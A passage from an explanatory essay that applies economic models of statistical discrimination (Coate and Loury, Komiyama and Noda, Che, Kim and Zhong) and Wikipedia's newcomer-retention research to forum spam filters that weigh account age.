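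The second step also explains the apparent conflict with Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, who showed that dropping a feature can make a model more accurate when its labels are biased. A planner who can correct the scores has no reason to drop a feature, but a forum that uses the scores as they are may do better without account age.

### Quotas

Coate and Loury asked how a government could end the self-confirming low expectations in their model. The simplest rule would make employers apply one standard to both groups. In the earlier example, employers promoted workers with unclear test results in group W but not in group B. If they promoted such workers in both groups, 75% of each group would train. But an outsider could enforce this rule only by seeing everything the employer saw about each worker, so Coate and Loury studied a quota that requires employers to promote the same share of each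 group.

In the example, employers promote about 81% of group W and 6% of group B. If B makes up less than about a ninth of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply is to promote more of B without changing W's rate. Employers still believe that only 25% of B has trained. Promoting everyone in B with a clear pass or an unclear result would raise B's rate to only 44%, so to reach 81% they also promote two-thirds of those who clearly fail.

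An untrained member of B now has a 75% chance of promotion, and a trained member is certain to be promoted. Training raises the chance of promotion by 25 percentage points, as it did before the quota, so 25% of the group trains and employers' low opinion of the group remains correct. Coate and Loury call this outcome "patronizing". If the government lifted the quota, employers would go back to refusing to promote most of group B.

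Under other conditions, a quota is certain to end the stereotype. Coate and Loury say this is roughly when the test reveals little about who has trained, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even with the strongest incentives.

Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007), in *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, easily reproduced the good outcome in a laboratory but not the patronising one, because participants invested more than the theory predicted. They attribute the extra investment to a "certainty effect", the extra value people place on a sure result. A worker who can turn a 75% chance of promotion into a certainty may train even when the expected gain is too small to justify it.

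A forum can see every input to its own filter, so it doesn't have the regulator's problem. It can require a likelihood ratio of 396 before removing anyone's post, which means a threshold of about 0.978 for newcomers if 10% of their posts are advertisements. This holds all content to one standard, but it leaves up newcomers' advertisements with ratios between 36 and 396.

Equal removal rates would be a worse rule. In Coate and Loury's model, the two groups start out identical, but new and old forum accounts differ from the start because some people open accounts only to sell things. To equalise the rates, a forum would have to leave up obvious advertisements from newcomers or delete honest posts by old members.

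Lighter automatic enforcement also strengthens or weakens newcomers' incentives, depending on how strict the filter already is. Suppose a newcomer can improve a recommendation by adding a photo of the broken tripod.

| Enforcement | Chance the post stays up, no photograph | Chance with a photograph | Gain from adding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 5% | 15% | 10 points |
| Moderate | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
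| Very light | 95% | 100% | 5 points |

Relaxing a very strict filter gives newcomers more reason to make the effort, while relaxing a moderate one gives them less. Coate and Loury found the same pattern when one group starts with a disadvantage, such as worse schooling. A small preference for that group narrows the gap in good jobs in both cases, but it narrows the gap in skill only if the standards are strict and widens it if they are already lenient.

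They also found that paying workers who win the better job is generally a safer way to end a stereotype than paying employers to promote them. The payment gives workers more reason to train, whatever standard employers set. A forum could similarly lift a newcomer's posting limits after a few good posts, instead of overlooking bad ones. This reward can't help if the filter removes everything newcomers write, because no newcomer would expect to earn it, so the forum would first have to let some posts through.

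### Temporary preference for a little-known group

A group can also suffer because decision-makers have seen too few of its members. Komiyama and Noda (2020), in *On Statistical Discrimination as a Failure of Social Learning*, model a sequence of firms that each hire one worker. The firms have no prejudice and share their records, and the groups are equally skilled. But firms must learn separately how to interpret each group's applications, and they discover a worker's skill only after hiring.

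If the first few hires from a small group happen to do badly, later firms avoid the group, so no new evidence corrects the mistake. Komiyama and Noda call this perpetual underestimation. When the groups are the same size, the expected total loss from poor hiring grows roughly with the square root of the number of hires, so the loss per hire shrinks towards zero. But when one group is larger, the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of hires, so the loss per hire does not shrink towards zero.

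The same thing could happen on a forum that is spreading to new countries. Suppose 20% of posts with links are advertisements in every country, and the forum blocks links from a country if at least three of the first five it checks are advertisements. It will block about 6% of countries by chance. If nobody checks the blocked posts, the forum will never find out that those countries are no different from the rest. Wrongly allowing links from a country would be easier to correct, because users can complain about advertisements they see.

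Komiyama and Noda propose a subsidy that makes firms judge each candidate by the top of the plausible range for that person's skill. The range is wide for a little-known group and narrows as data arrive, so the advantage this gives the group shrinks by itself. In an improved version, the subsidy stops once the data are rich enough, and its total cost hardly grows with the number of hires.

They are less enthusiastic about the Rooney Rule, which requires employers to interview at least one minority finalist. They suggest using it temporarily because it gives underestimated candidates a chance to show their skill but can take opportunities from skilled majority candidates.

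In a laboratory experiment for *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018) paid participants acting as firms to hire from a disfavoured group, varying the size and length of the subsidy. According to Komiyama and Noda, later results from this work showed that the benefits fade if the subsidy ends before people's beliefs have changed.

A forum could apply the idea by using the low end of the plausible range for the share of a country's posts that are advertisements. Three advertisements in five posts are consistent with a true share from about 15% to 95%, so the forum would leave the country's posts up and keep checking. If 80 of the first 100 posts were advertisements, the low end would be about 71%, and the forum could begin blocking the country's posts.

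The forum would need no subsidy because it benefits from what it learns, whereas each firm in the model hires only once. It would need reviewers, though, because leaving a post up reveals little unless someone checks it, while an employer learns about a worker simply by hiring them. The remedy also suits small language communities better than newcomers in general. Newcomers are usually numerous, so they lack data mainly when a filter removes their posts before anyone reads them.

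Buyers' preference for one of two identical groups of sellers can sustain itself even when the rating system is unbiased. *Statistical Discrimination in Ratings-Guided Markets* (Che, Kim and Zhong, 2019) describes sellers whose quality changes over time and whose ratings may be corrected after each sale. Suppose quality switches between good and bad once a year on average, and each sale has a 50% chance of correcting a wrong rating. A good rating is then right 75% of the time for sellers with 4 sales a year, and 90% of the time for those with 16. Buying more from one group therefore makes its good ratings more reliable, which gives buyers a reason to keep favouring it.

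On a forum, closer checking could have the opposite effect. If moderators read everything newcomers post and little of what regulars post, ten posts without a removal are stronger evidence of honesty for a newcomer than for a regular. A filter that counts removals but not checks will treat the two records the same.

### Newcomers who leave

The best-known evidence on rejected newcomers comes from the English Wikipedia, where the number of active editors peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then fell. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) tested whether newcomers had become worse. Reviewers judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates of the edits.

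The share of newcomers who seemed to be acting in good faith fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, then stayed roughly level. Over the following year, the treatment of good-faith newcomers changed sharply.

| Good-faith newcomers | Early 2006 | Early 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit reverted in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Still editing at least two months later | 25.6% | 11.7% |

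Among 1,708 good-faith newcomers, those with a reverted edit had about 40% lower odds of staying, after adjustment for factors such as how much they edited and when they joined. But reverts alone can't explain most of the decline in retention. At the 2006 rate of 26%, 40% lower odds would mean that about 17% of reverted newcomers stayed. Reverting another 12% of newcomers would therefore account for about 1 percentage point of the 14-point fall.

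Reverts made with automated tools were more strongly associated with leaving, but that estimate is very imprecise. One reason may be that the tools made rejection less personal. When newcomers tried to discuss a revert, editors who had used the fast reviewing tool Huggle replied 7% of the time, while those who had reverted by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Halfaker and colleagues also found that deleted contributions predicted leaving and that newer editors had less success in changing Wikipedia's rules.

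*Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects* (TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, 2018) repeated much of the analysis on wikis hosted by Wikia, now Fandom. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) puts the sample at 740 wikis. Newcomers were again less likely to stay after a rejection, and the average wiki also grew and then declined. The wikis started at different times, so an outside event such as the rise of Facebook is unlikely to explain the decline. The replication did not separate good-faith newcomers from vandals, and tool-based reverts were too rare to study.

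Neither study assigned reverts at random, so the reverted newcomers may have been less skilled or less committed from the start. A large Wikipedia experiment tested whether a homepage that suggests tasks helps newcomers. *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026) reports that among 244,060 people on 27 Wikipedias, the homepage slightly increased the share who made a first edit but had no effect on retention or edit quality. The homepage did not change how other editors judged newcomers' work, so the experiment does not show whether gentler enforcement would keep more newcomers.

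On Wikipedia, reverts of good-faith newcomers tripled while the share of newcomers acting in good faith held steady. This doesn't look much like Arrow's loop, in which harsh treatment discourages people from improving. However, the study behind these figures judged only first sessions, so it could have missed newcomers who stayed but stopped trying.

Departures can still make a group look worse. Suppose 1,000 people join a site, 800 in good faith and 200 not, and 20 of the 200 are still active after two months. Those 20 make up 9% of the remaining accounts if 25.6% of the good-faith members stay, but 18% if only 11.7% do. A classifier trained on the remaining accounts will learn that two-month-old accounts are twice as risky in the second case, although no one is behaving any worse.

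The remedy depends on whether newcomers have stopped making an effort or good newcomers are leaving. In the first case, leniency may weaken their incentives further, as a patronising quota can. In the second, a site can keep more good newcomers by making fewer mistakes, without waiting for anyone to improve, though this won't bring back those who have already left.

### Account age can be waited for or bought

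Economists' models of discrimination usually treat group membership as fixed, but account age changes. A new account becomes old if its owner waits, and an advertiser can buy an old one instead. Using account age in a filter therefore changes who has old accounts.

Suppose a forum gets 10,000 posts from new accounts, including 1,000 advertisements, and 10,000 from old accounts, including 100 advertisements. If half of the advertisements from new accounts move to old ones, advertisements fall to 5.3% of posts from new accounts and rise to 5.7% of posts from old ones. Account age is then almost useless for predicting whether a post is an advertisement. But a filter trained before the move will still estimate the odds of advertising as 11 times higher for a post from a new account than for the same post from an old one, and honest newcomers will bear most of the harm.

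Buying an aged account is worthwhile for an advertiser if the extra posts that survive the filter earn more than the account costs. If an aged account costs $5, each surviving advertisement earns $1, and the filter removes 90% of advertisements from new accounts but 20% from aged ones, the purchase pays for itself by the eighth post. A stricter filter for new accounts makes aged accounts more valuable.

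Waiting out a minimum account age may be even easier. An advertiser can open 100 accounts and leave them idle for a month, while a photographer with a broken tripod wants advice today. The minimum therefore burdens the honest user more than the patient advertiser, when a useful test should do the reverse. It would also miss many offenders. In Tonneau and colleagues' Twitter data, half of the suspended users whose sampled tweet was a scam or adult content had accounts at least 279 days old.

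A forum that keeps account age in its filter has to keep measuring how much age helps, using recent posts that reviewers have checked. It can also count useful contributions instead of days. Idle accounts don't accumulate useful contributions, although an advertiser can now have a language model write them.
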